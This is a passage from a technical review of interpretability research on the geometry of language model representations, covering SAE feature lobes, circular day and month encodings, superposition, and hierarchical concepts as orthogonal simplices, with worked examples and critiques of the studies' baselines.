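However, the displacements also shared a substantial component. Their mean squared angle from the average direction was between 0.43 and 0.75 square radians, or a typical angle of about 38° to 50°, well below the 90° or so expected for unrelated directions. If the deviations from the average were independent, two displacements would have a cosine of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. A constant vector is therefore a fair first approximation to the change, as Hu and colleagues accept, but it omits a part that varies by word.

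That remaining part is similar across models. Hu and colleagues measured how similar a word's displacement in Qwen2.5 7B was to those of other words. They then predicted the word's displacement in a second model by averaging the other words' displacements there, weighted by these similarities. After they subtracted the average displacement, the predictions for held-out words still pointed partly in the right direction, while predictions from shuffled weights did not.

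This resembles Cowley and colleagues' finding that two sets of concepts can have the same internal pattern without parallel sides. Hu and colleagues did not add the displacements to any model's activations, so it remains unknown whether later layers depend on the word-specific part.

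## Clusters and curves among sparse features

Li and colleagues searched for crystals among SAE features and found mostly noise. They also looked for structure at two larger scales, which they compare to the lobes of a brain and the shape of a galaxy. The positive results at these scales do come from decoder vectors.

### Lobes of features that occur together

Li and colleagues asked whether features that are active in the same stretches of text also have similar decoder vectors. They ran Gemma 2 2B on 50,000 documents, divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and recorded which of about 16,000 features in a layer 12 SAE had a strength above 1 somewhere in each block. For every pair of features they then calculated the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If n₁₁ blocks contain both features, n₁₀ only the first, n₀₁ only the second and n₀₀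 neither, then

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √[(n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀)].

Suppose a feature for Python code and a feature for algebra are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks:

| | Algebra active | Algebra inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Python active | 60 | 40 |
| Python inactive | 40 | 860 |

The numerator is 60 × 860 − 40 × 40 = 50,000 and the denominator is 90,000, so φ is 0.56. If the two features were independent, both would be active in 10 blocks and φ would be zero. The percentage of blocks in which two features agree would be a poor substitute for φ. Two rare features that are each active in 10 blocks, but never in the same one, agree in 98% of blocks, although their φ is −0.01.

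Li and colleagues sorted the features into groups, or "lobes", with spectral clustering, which treats the features as a network with φ as the strength of each link and cuts the network where the links are weak. The researcher chooses the number of groups. With two lobes, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. Clustering with four other measures of co-occurrence also produced a lobe for code and mathematics.

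None of this uses the decoder vectors, so Li and colleagues could test whether the lobes matched the features' positions in space. They clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors and calculated the mutual information between the two groupings, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder vector and tested it on held-out features. The null hypothesis was that features that occur together are scattered uniformly through the space. To simulate it, they shuffled the labels of the cosine clusters in the first test and replaced the decoder vectors with random ones in the second. The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations above chance, respectively.

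### Chance as a weak baseline

These numbers show that the match is not an accident, but they are a poor measure of how close it is. With so many features, chance results vary so little that even a loose match lies far outside their range. If both groupings divided 16,384 features into two equal halves, mutual information 954 standard deviations above chance would require them to agree on only about 64% of features, compared with 50% by chance.

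There is also reason to expect some match from almost any SAE. A feature becomes active when the activation lines up well enough with its encoder vector. If encoder and decoder vectors point in similar directions, two features with similar decoder vectors will respond to similar activations, so they will tend to appear in the same documents. Li and colleagues' random decoder vectors broke this link, because the lobe labels still came from the trained SAE. A fairer baseline would also use random encoder vectors and recompute which features are active together.

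Even a close match would not show that the lobes have separate functions. Neuroscientists call a brain region functional because it supports particular abilities, and damage to it impairs those abilities. A lobe is just a group of SAE features that appear in the same kind of document. To show that the lobes differ in function, one would have to switch off the code lobe and check that the model got worse at code but not at English.

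A randomly initialised language model would make another good control, since it has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on randomly initialised versions of the open Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A second language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to identify which tokens activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only when a token received a new random vector each time it appeared.

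However, features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while most features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer. Heap and colleagues did not test for lobes or circles. Their random models would suit such a test, because words about code would still occur in the same documents but would no longer have related input embeddings. If lobes still appeared in these models, they would have to come from the method.

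In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with frozen decoder vectors preserved the language model's predictions only modestly less well than fully trained SAEs, and SAEs whose decoder vectors could move only slightly did about as well as fully trained ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the arrangement of an SAE's decoder vectors reflects the model.

### The overall shape of the dictionary

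At the largest scale, Li and colleagues compared the cloud of decoder vectors with a cloud of random points that spreads equally in all directions. They found that the variance of the decoder vectors along the kth principal component falls roughly as a power law in k. Over the first 100 components, the exponent was −0.47 at layer 12, −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. The 100th component therefore has about 11% of the variance of the first at layer 12, and about a third at layers 0 and 24.

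A finite random cloud is also uneven. For 16,384 random points in 2,304 dimensions, random matrix theory predicts variances between 0.39 and 1.89 times the average. The measured decline is steeper, which is unsurprising for a trained model. Luisto found that even raw input embeddings crowd together in some directions, so an evenly spread cloud was never a likely alternative.

Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer directions. However, the power law was much weaker for the model's activations than for the SAE features, and they do not determine why. At least part of the pattern may therefore come from the SAE. They also estimated how strongly the features cluster at each layer, but the result is hard to interpret because they define "clustering entropy" so that it rises with clustering, yet cite its lower values in the middle layers as a sign of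 stronger clustering.

### Circles of days and months

Circles have stronger support because researchers have changed them and observed the effect. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that need more than one dimension. They grouped SAE features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and examined the principal components of these reconstructions. The days of the week and the months each appeared in order around a circle in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did the years of the 20th century in GPT-2.

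Engels and colleagues then gave models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The table shows how many the models answered correctly.

| Model | Days (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers. GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so finding a shape in a model doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

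For the other two models, Engels and colleagues intervened on the activation of the day or month in the question:

1. Reduce the activations to their first five principal components.
2. Fit a linear map that sends day number α to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7) on a circle. For months, divide by 12 instead.
3. Build a new activation that has another day's position on the circle and the average value in every other respect.
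4. Let the model continue, and compare its scores for the old and new answers.

In the question "Two days from Monday is", moving the day's position on the circle from Monday to Friday should change the answer from Wednesday to Sunday. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, after such changes, the new answer's score was on average 2.58 higher than the old one's. The model exponentiates scores to get probabilities, so this gap corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 for the new answer. In the early layers of both models, changing only the position on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with the other day's. In Mistral, the effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the question.

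Intervening on the circle also usually worked better than replacing all five components, but the comparison is uneven because the two interventions treated the rest of the activation differently. Engels and colleagues set the rest to its average when they intervened on the circle, but left it unchanged when they replaced the five components, so it may still have contained the original day.

The fitted map raises a further difficulty. If each day had a single activation, a linear map from five dimensions could on average account for 5/6 of the variation in a circle with its seven days in random order. A successful intervention might therefore show only that the chosen plane separates the days. Engels and colleagues have good evidence against this, because they repeated the test in a plane that their search of SAE features had found without using a fitted circle. An invertible linear map within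 a plane can rotate, stretch or reflect a ring of points, but it cannot reorder them. In that plane, the new answer still scored 2.01 higher than the old one, or odds of about 7 to 1.

Further tests suggest that Mistral uses the angle on the circle to predict the day. When Engels and colleagues moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, the predicted day depended mainly on the direction from the centre. Adding "very early" or "very late" also shifted a weekday towards the previous or the next day, respectively. Their search found few other interpretable shapes, though, and they leave open whether such shapes are rare or the method missed them.

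### Why features have particular positions

An ordered circle of features does not fit the superposition hypothesis of Elhage and colleagues, in which the small departures from right angles between features are a meaningless side effect of crowding.

Mendel explains the problem with a thought experiment in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a 2024 essay written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. One person describes a model's activations to another by listing every feature, what it means and when it is active. The second person could then build a copy of the activations that assigns each feature a random direction. Every feature would be active on the same text as before, but the weekdays would no longer form a circle, and a model that relied on the circle could not use the copy. Sending the decoder vectors too would fix the copy but would not explain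 the geometry, because nobody understands what information the vectors' positions contain. Mendel concludes that the superposition hypothesis needs to be supplemented or replaced.

One possible supplement is the correlations between features. A review published with Mendel's essay objects that the full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the positions themselves. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested this idea on a small network in which they knew the true features. Each input lists which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. The network gives word i a vector wᵢ, compresses the list into fewer dimensions by adding up the vectors of the words present, and rebuilds each entry as

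f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ_(j≠i) (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ).

Here fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The middle sum is interference from other words, which the superposition hypothesis treats as noise.

But interference from a related word can help. Suppose the vector for "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.8, its dot product with the vector for "December" is 0.4, and the constant is −0.2. If both words are present, the rebuilt value for "Christmas" is 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1, which is correct. If only "December" is present, the value is 0.2, a small error. When the words often appear together, placing their vectors close to each other reduces the network's overall error, and shorter vectors are then sufficient.

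With 200 dimensions, the trained network's word vectors formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights, as language-model training often does. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. The network never predicts text or uses the words for anything, so topic clusters, including lobes like those in Gemma, can arise from correlations and compression alone. This agrees with the co-occurrence theory of Karkada and colleagues, who derived the same circle of months for word vectors.

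*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) directly checks whether correlations between inputs fix the positions of features. It compared ten small networks that differed only in their random starting point. With 90 features in 30 dimensions, the cosines between features in one network had a correlation of 0.80 with those in another when the inputs were correlated throughout, and 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated.

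However, the data alone do not determine the shape. When Prieto and colleagues gave a network 12 artificial features with circular correlations, it arranged them in a circle if it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs if it had six to ten, and at right angles if it had 12. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes, one must interpret a shape together with the training objective and the statistics of the features.

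Some shapes arise without any correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to judge the relative positions of American cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver, from data in which no pair of cities appeared more than once. The network still learned a map, because the task required coordinates. When they kept only the directions that encoded the map coordinates, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed only those directions, it fell to 22%. The circle of weekdays in Mistral could have both origins, since correlations may have produced it and the model may then have learned to calculate with it.

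Correlations therefore answer much, but not all, of Mendel's argument. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, and Mendel doubts that a table of that many correlations counts as an explanation. A simple rule, such as months co-occurring according to their distance in the calendar, is much closer to an explanation, but such rules are known for only a few sets of concepts.

### Angles between opposites

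Human judgements also offer a way to test whether angles are meaningful. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) used a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales such as soft to hard and beautiful to ugly, and analysed 32 of the scales. They computed each word's vector by averaging activations over four prompts about the word, and each scale's axis by averaging the difference vectors of ten pairs of opposites. Despite its title, the paper does not use SAE features.

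In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, the words' positions along every axis correlated with people's ratings, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 to over 0.8. The cosine between two axes also predicted how closely people's ratings on the two corresponding scales were related. The first three principal components accounted for more than 45% of the variance among the 32 axes in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one, compared with the 9% expected if the axes were orthogonal and equally long.

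Kozlowski and Boutyline then added one axis to the activation of a word and asked the model to rate the word on a different scale. For example, moving "piano" towards "beautiful" should make the model more likely to call it soft. These side effects were larger when the two axes had a higher cosine similarity. Part of this follows from geometry, since a step along one axis also moves the word along any axis that isn't orthogonal to it. But the model's answers also changed to match, so later layers must respond to these directions. The effects were much weaker in the 70B model, including on the scale the researchers meant to change.

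The result is good evidence that near-orthogonality isn't a general rule for concepts, but it doesn't show where the angles come from. "Beautiful" and "soft" probably occur in similar contexts, so word vectors built from co-occurrence might reproduce much of the same pattern. The study did not compare the models with such vectors.

### How sparse autoencoders break up a curve

A shape in the activations can be hard to see in an SAE because each feature has only one direction. Suppose an SAE can use only one feature at a time to reconstruct points on a circle of radius 1. With 8 evenly spaced features, a point can be up to 22.5° from the nearest one, which gives a maximum squared error of sin² 22.5°, or about 15%. With 24 features, the largest angle is 7.5° and the maximum error is under 2%. The SAE can therefore reduce its loss by giving each short arc its own feature. *Understanding sparse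 autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) demonstrates this with small SAEs and raises the concern that a large SAE might devote features to such curves instead of to rarer concepts.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes three ways to represent a manifold, meaning a curve or surface. In "capture", a small fixed group of features acts as axes for the whole shape. In "shattering", each feature covers a separate piece. In "dilution", many features cover overlapping pieces, and no small group accounts for the whole.

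The study trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how many features were needed to reconstruct concepts such as temperature, colour and the days of the week. There were many more features than dimensions occupied by each shape, which indicates dilution. Some of the features for calendar years responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, and others carried information about the decade. In the temperature example from Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a feature for cold weather is active at one end of the curve and a feature for extreme heat at the other.

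Cosine similarity between decoder vectors is an unreliable test of whether two features belong to the same curve. If features for the seven days of the week were evenly spaced on a flat circle around the origin, Monday and Tuesday would have a cosine of 0.62, but Monday and Wednesday would have a cosine of −0.22. In a test with three features each for days, colours and temperature, cosine similarity failed to recover the three groups, while measures of which features are active together succeeded. Engels and colleagues could still find circles using cosine similarity because one of their methods links close neighbours into chains, which can extend all the way around a circle.

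*Projecting Assumptions*, by Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, shows that each SAE design builds in assumptions about the shape of concepts and can miss concepts that violate them. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B with the same design and training data but different random starting points shared only 30% of their features. Curves could explain part of this difference, since there are many equally good ways to divide a circle into arcs.

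An SAE may divide a curve into arcs or split "queen" into a royal and a female feature, so a shape that is absent among the features may still be present in the activations. A search for crystals should combine the features first and examine the reconstructed activations, which preserve the shape if the reconstruction error is small. Li and colleagues found no crystals among SAE features, but this splitting can't be the whole reason, because most of the unfiltered activations they examined were also far from forming parallelograms.

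## Categories as simplices and hierarchy as right angles

Li and colleagues searched a model's vectors for shapes and then tried to interpret them. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Park, Choe and colleagues instead started from the formula for the next token, derived the shape that a taxonomy should have, and checked whether real models have it. They concluded that sibling categories, such as mammal, bird and fish, lie at the corners of a simplex, and that each level of a taxonomy is at right angles to the level above.

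The theory covers only the model's last step, in which the probability of token y after text x is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), with λ(x) the final activation and γ(y) the unembedding vector. Adding a vector v to the activation changes the log odds of token y₁ over token y₀ by

v · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)),

whatever the text. The odds therefore stay the same exactly when v is at right angles to the difference between the two unembedding vectors.

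### Concepts that vary independently

Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Sex and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of male or female and English or French. English-to-French and English-to-German aren't separable, since a word can't change to French and to German at once. A direction represents a concept if adding it to the activation makes the concept more likely and leaves the probabilities of all causally separable concepts unchanged.

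Because right angles depend on the choice of coordinates, the theory has to specify one. The causal inner product is a way of measuring angles under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. Using it amounts to changing coordinates:

g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ₀) and ℓ(x) = A⁻ᵀ λ(x),

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose. The predictions stay the same because the new dot product differs from the old one only by λ(x) · γ₀, which is equal for every token and cancels. Park and colleagues estimate A by whitening. They set A to the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors and γ₀ to their mean, counting each token in the vocabulary once.

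Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and two dimensions:

| Token | Original vector γ | Whitened vector g |
|---|---|---|
| king | (−3, −3) | (−1, −1) |
| queen | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| roi | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| reine | (3, 3) | (1, 1) |

The mean is zero and the covariance matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its inverse square root A has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3), and multiplying each original vector by A gives the last column. Whitening changes queen − king from (4, 2) to (2, 0) and roi − king from (2, 4) to (0, 2), which widens the angle between them from 37° to 90°.

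We can also use the new coordinates to choose what to add to an activation. Adding (4, 2) to λ raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 20, but it also raises the log odds of "roi" over "king" by 16. Adding the whitened difference (2, 0) to ℓ raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 4 and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged. In the new coordinates, the difference between two tokens is also the vector that moves an activation from one to the other.

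Whitening works here because each combination of sex and language appears equally often among the four tokens. Without "reine", whitening would turn the other three tokens into an equilateral triangle, with the two steps 60° apart. Whitening is therefore a good estimate of the causal inner product only if separable concepts are also roughly uncorrelated across the vocabulary.

### Why a concept vector has a length

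Pairs such as king and queen define the male-to-female concept, but "dog" has no counterpart that differs only in not being an animal. Park and colleagues therefore define "is an animal" by the set of all animal tokens. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness also lacks pairs that differ only in that respect, and that a single pair of tokens can fit several concepts.

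They also require that adding the animal direction leave everything below "animal" in the hierarchy unchanged, as well as separable concepts. If the direction made "dog" more likely relative to "cat", it would represent a blend of "animal" and "dog".

This requirement determines how tokens project onto the direction. Let u be a vector of length one that represents "animal". Adding it can't change the odds of "dog" over "cat", so u · g(dog) must equal u · g(cat). By the same argument, all animal tokens share one value and all other tokens share a lower one. With a suitable origin, the lower value is zero:

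u · g(y) = b if y is an animal, and 0 if it is not.

The concept vector is v_animal = b u. It points in the direction that makes animals more likely, and its length is the animal tokens' projection onto that direction. Subtraction needs the length. If "mammal" and "animal" were only directions, the direction of mammal − animal would depend on the lengths chosen for them.

Park and colleagues do not expect training to produce exactly equal projections. They expect animal tokens to scatter narrowly around b and other tokens around zero. Their estimate of the concept vector, a variant of LDA, is

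u = C⁻¹m / ‖C⁻¹m‖ and v = (u · m) u,

where m is the average of the category's whitened vectors and C is their covariance matrix. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the members differ from each other, so their projections become more alike. A category may have only 50 words in 2,048 dimensions, too few to estimate C directly, so Park and colleagues use a shrinkage method, which blends the measured covariances with a simpler matrix.

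### From animal to mammal

The main theorem follows in three steps:

1. The vector v_mammal − v_animal has one dot product with every mammal token and a lower one with every other animal token. Adding it moves the output from other animals to mammals.
2. The contrast between mammals and other animals lies below "animal" in the hierarchy, so adding v_animal must not change it.
3. Under the causal inner product, a vector that leaves a contrast unchanged is at right angles to that contrast's own vector. Therefore v_animal · (v_mammal − v_animal) = 0.

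For example, if all mammals are at (2, 2), all birds at (2, −2) and every other token at (0, 0), then the animal vector is (2, 0) and the mammal vector is (2, 2). Their difference, (0, 2), is at right angles to the animal vector.

The third step depends heavily on the coordinates. Suppose the mammals are at (2, 1) and the birds at (2, −1). The animal vector is still (2, 0) and still leaves the odds of mammals over birds unchanged. The mammal vector is now (0.8, 1.6), which has a dot product of 3.2 with every mammal and zero with every other token, as the definition requires. But mammal − animal is (−1.2, 1.6), which is at 127° to the animal vector. Doubling the second coordinate restores the right angle and changes no predictions if the activations are adjusted to match. Whitening makes nearly the same correction. If mammals and birds each make up 0.5% of the vocabulary, it stretches the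 second axis 1.99 times as much as the first. The right angle therefore depends on both the model's vectors and the whitening.

Similar arguments give three more right angles:

- between animal and bird − mammal
- between animal − plant and bird − mammal
- between animal − organism and mammal − animal

Suppose the model can assign any probabilities to mammal, bird and fish. It can then make fish more likely without changing the odds of mammal over bird. If the three concept vectors lay on one line, no step along that line could do this, so they must form a triangle. By the same reasoning, the vectors for k such categories form a simplex with k − 1 dimensions. Park and colleagues call this simplex the representation of the whole set of categories.

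A simplex is a weak prediction because it does not specify the lengths of the sides. Any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, which four random vectors in 2,048 dimensions almost never do. The prediction of right angles between levels is more specific.

Those right angles determine how nested categories combine. Organisms divide into animals and plants, which form a line segment. Mammal, bird, reptile and fish form a tetrahedron, and elephant, tiger and dog form a triangle within the mammals. The three shapes use one, three and two dimensions, all at right angles to each other, so the combined shape has six. In general, a taxonomy with n lowest-level categories needs n − 1 dimensions. A model with 2,048 dimensions therefore can't contain an exact version of this structure that covers every kind of thing it has a word for.

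### WordNet in Gemma and Llama 3

Park and colleagues tested the theory mainly on the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B (an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B), which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific. A category contains every word below it, so "dog" counts as both a mammal and an animal. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories.

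Park and colleagues first estimated each noun category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. They scaled the projections so that the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. The training words average 1 by construction. For most categories, the held-out words also averaged near 1, while random words averaged near 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the tokens, the held-out averages fell to near 0. This is good evidence that members of a category share a direction, but it may overstate how well the direction extends to new words, because "dog" can be in the training set while "dogs" is in the test set.

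They then added the vector for a contrast between two parent categories to the final activation and calculated the change in log odds for pairs of tokens:

| Contrast added | Change for that contrast | Contrast lower in the hierarchy | Change for lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
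| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The theory fits the averages well but fails for individual words. It requires the odds of every mammal over every reptile to stay the same, but a change of one standard deviation, 1.22, multiplies or divides those odds by about 3.4.

This intervention is also weaker evidence than the interventions on the circle of weekdays. Its effect on the log odds is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two tokens' vectors, so it repeats the geometric measurement in other units. There is no later computation that the change could affect or fail to affect. Park and colleagues also held out no words when they estimated these vectors.

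Even an ideal vector would have side effects. Suppose the next word after "This is my" is "father" with probability 0.4, "mother" with 0.1 and "friend" with 0.5. A male-to-female vector that quadruples the weight of "mother" brings the total for the two parents to 0.8. To keep the probability of "friend" at 0.5, the vector must also multiply the weight of "friend" by 1.6. If "father" had started at 0.1 and "mother" at 0.4, that factor would have to be 3.4. A fixed vector multiplies the weight of "friend" by the same factor in both cases, so it must change the probability of "friend" in at least one of them.

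Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) found such leaks in Gemma 3 4B in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, which shares three authors with the WordNet study. When they added a vector for changing verbs to the third person, which should turn "maintain" into "maintains", much of the probability went to the word "to" along the way. They now argue that a flat geometry can't capture the semantic structure of these activations. Their alternative adds the vector to the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities, and then finds the activation that produces this new average. The resulting activation depends on the text.

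### What the right angles had to beat

Park and colleagues next measured the cosine between each parent's vector and the difference child − parent. The final version of the paper compares the result with two baselines and repeats the measurement with vectors estimated from a random 70% of each category's words, drawn separately for each category:

| Vectors | All words | Separate 70% samples |
|---|---|---|
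| Real | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Real, with a random category as parent | Far from 0 | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled among tokens | Near 0 | About −0.2 |

The random parents rule out high dimension alone as the explanation. If child and parent were unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between child − parent and parent would be about −0.71, because child − parent includes the negative of the parent. The cosine is zero only if the child's vector extends exactly as far in the parent's direction as the parent's own vector does.

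Another explanation, shown by the shuffled vectors, is that every mammal word is also an animal word. Suppose 200 animal words, 50 of them mammals, have random vectors of squared length d, all at right angles to each other. If each concept vector is the plain average of its word vectors, which Park and colleagues say their estimates resemble, then the dot product of the mammal and animal averages is d/200, because only the 50 shared words contribute. The dot product of the animal average with itself is also d/200. The difference between the two averages is therefore at right angles to the animal average, even though the vectors contain no meaning.

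The separate samples reduce this overlap. In the same example, they would contain 35 mammals and 140 animals, with some of the 35 missing from the 140. The expected cosine falls to about −0.16, close to the −0.2 that Park and colleagues found for shuffled vectors. The cosine for the real vectors stays near zero, so a category's average must be stable when some of its words change, which shows that the words have something in common.

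However, inclusion still constrains the result. If the animal average is the weighted average of its subgroups, the dot products of child − parent with the parent must average zero with the same weights, however the subgroups are arranged. The individual cosines are also close to zero, which supports the theory because inclusion alone does not guarantee it.

These controls matter because the paper's first version had fewer of them, and *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* objected that the right angles occur practically everywhere. The right angles depend on the choice of coordinates. When Park and colleagues centred Gemma's vectors without whitening them, the cosines were no longer close to zero. Results for verbs, and for nouns in Llama 3 8B, were similar to the main ones.

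Sibling categories provide the evidence least affected by inclusion. The vectors for categories that are close in WordNet, such as mammal and bird, had high cosine similarity. Shuffling removed this similarity but kept the similarity between parents and children, as one would expect if only the parent-child similarity came from shared words.

Park and colleagues explain that the mammal and bird vectors share the animal vector as a component, but this does not guarantee a high cosine. In the example with mammals at (2, 2) and birds at (2, −2), both contain (2, 0), but they are at right angles because their other components point in opposite directions. In the exact theory, every bird token has a dot product of zero with the mammal vector. If the bird vector is close to the average bird token, a high cosine between the two categories means that birds typically score well above zero on the mammal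 vector. Real categories therefore seem to overlap more than the theory allows. The earlier test would have missed this overlap because it compared members with random words, most of which have nothing to do with animals.

### Languages as categories

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the same framework to languages in Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They chose four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). For each of the 28 pairs of languages, they averaged the differences between the unembedding vectors of words and their translations.

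To test whether a language pair has a consistent direction, they left out one translation at a time, estimated the direction from the others, and projected the omitted translation onto it. Most translations had clearly positive projections, while the projections of differences between random words centred on zero. The direction was weaker for close languages such as Dutch and Swedish.

After whitening, most contrasts that did not share a language were nearly orthogonal. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce this result by itself, so they focus on the exceptions, which tended to involve related languages. Contrasts involving German also overlapped with a direction for capital letters, probably because German capitalises all nouns.

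The four Germanic languages formed a tetrahedron roughly at right angles to the direction for the whole family, and the Romance languages gave a similar result. The tetrahedron alone is poor evidence, for the reason given above, and the study reports no shuffled baseline for it. The lengths of its sides are more informative, because languages with more in common were closer together. The shape therefore reflects both category membership and degrees of similarity, which the theory allows but does not predict.

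The similarity may come partly from shared spelling. English, Dutch and Swedish all have the word "hand", and a token has the same unembedding vector in every language. All eight languages use the Latin alphabet, so a comparison with Russian or Japanese could help separate spelling from deeper similarities.

Adding the language vectors to activations shifted the odds between translated words in the expected direction but gave little control over the text the models produced. Marinov and colleagues attribute this to tokenisation and to the way each new word depends on the previous ones.

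### Hierarchies in the middle layers

The whitening method applies only to the last layer, because it relies on the unembedding vectors, and only to words that are single tokens, which excludes most names. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They studied locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms in four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, using only relations that the model got right in a multiple-choice test.

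In Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues measured how small changes to the activation for "Osaka" at layer 12 affect the activation for "Japan" at layer 21. They averaged over eight examples of the same kind to get a linear map from child to parent, with a separate map for each domain and level of the hierarchy. They then ran the map backwards to get a vector for "part of Japan", which they could compare with activations for cities.

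They tested the maps on separate branches of the hierarchy. For locations, they fitted them to Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. Accuracy is the share of children whose activation has its highest dot product with the correct parent's vector. Sakata and colleagues also intervened. To move Paris to Germany, they subtracted the vector for "part of France" from its activation at every layer and added the one for "part of Germany". They counted a success if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. The table shows results for examples that all four models had got right:

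| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B interventions | Qwen3 14B accuracy | Qwen3 14B interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 70% | 65% | 76% | 55% |
| Research topics | 53% | 12% | 58% | 12% |
| People | 88% | 64% | 85% | 25% |
| Organisations | 96% | 52% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 75% | 53% | 80% | 12% |

Unlike the intervention on Gemma's final activations, these changes pass through many further layers, so the successes show that the model's computation responds to them. In Qwen3 14B, a linear map finds the right parent for 80% of organisms, but changing the activation along the corresponding vectors rarely changes the answer, so the map's accuracy isn't enough to show that the computation responds to those vectors.

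The maps worked best when Sakata and colleagues limited them to about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of 3,072 to 5,120. Maps fitted to one domain often still identified parents in another, but interventions that used them there mostly failed. The dimensions that affect the output therefore seem to differ between domains, such as people and places.

Sakata and colleagues also argue that hierarchies have a similar overall shape in every domain. They compared shapes by tracking how points join into clusters and loops as the distance for connecting them grows. The average difference was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text. This comparison is uneven because the hierarchy vectors had passed through the fitted maps and had length one, while the nouns were raw activations. The results support a linear encoding of hierarchy, but they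 don't show whether the angles are right angles, because the researchers did not measure the angle between a parent and child − parent.

In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured those angles in intermediate layers as part of a study of 44 vision and language models. They represented each WordNet category by the average activation of its members. Parent and child had an average cosine of 0.72, while the vector child − parent had a cosine of about zero with the parent. The vectors from a parent to two of its children had a cosine of about −0.30 with each other. This pattern held at every layer.

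Averaging could produce much of this geometry. If a parent's members include those of its children, the children's differences from the parent must cancel out, so siblings' differences must point partly away from each other. With four children of equal size, evenly spread around the parent, the cosine between any two differences would be −1/3. The differences would also be at right angles to the parent on average, as they are for WordNet categories in Gemma. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* derives the same right angle from text statistics alone.

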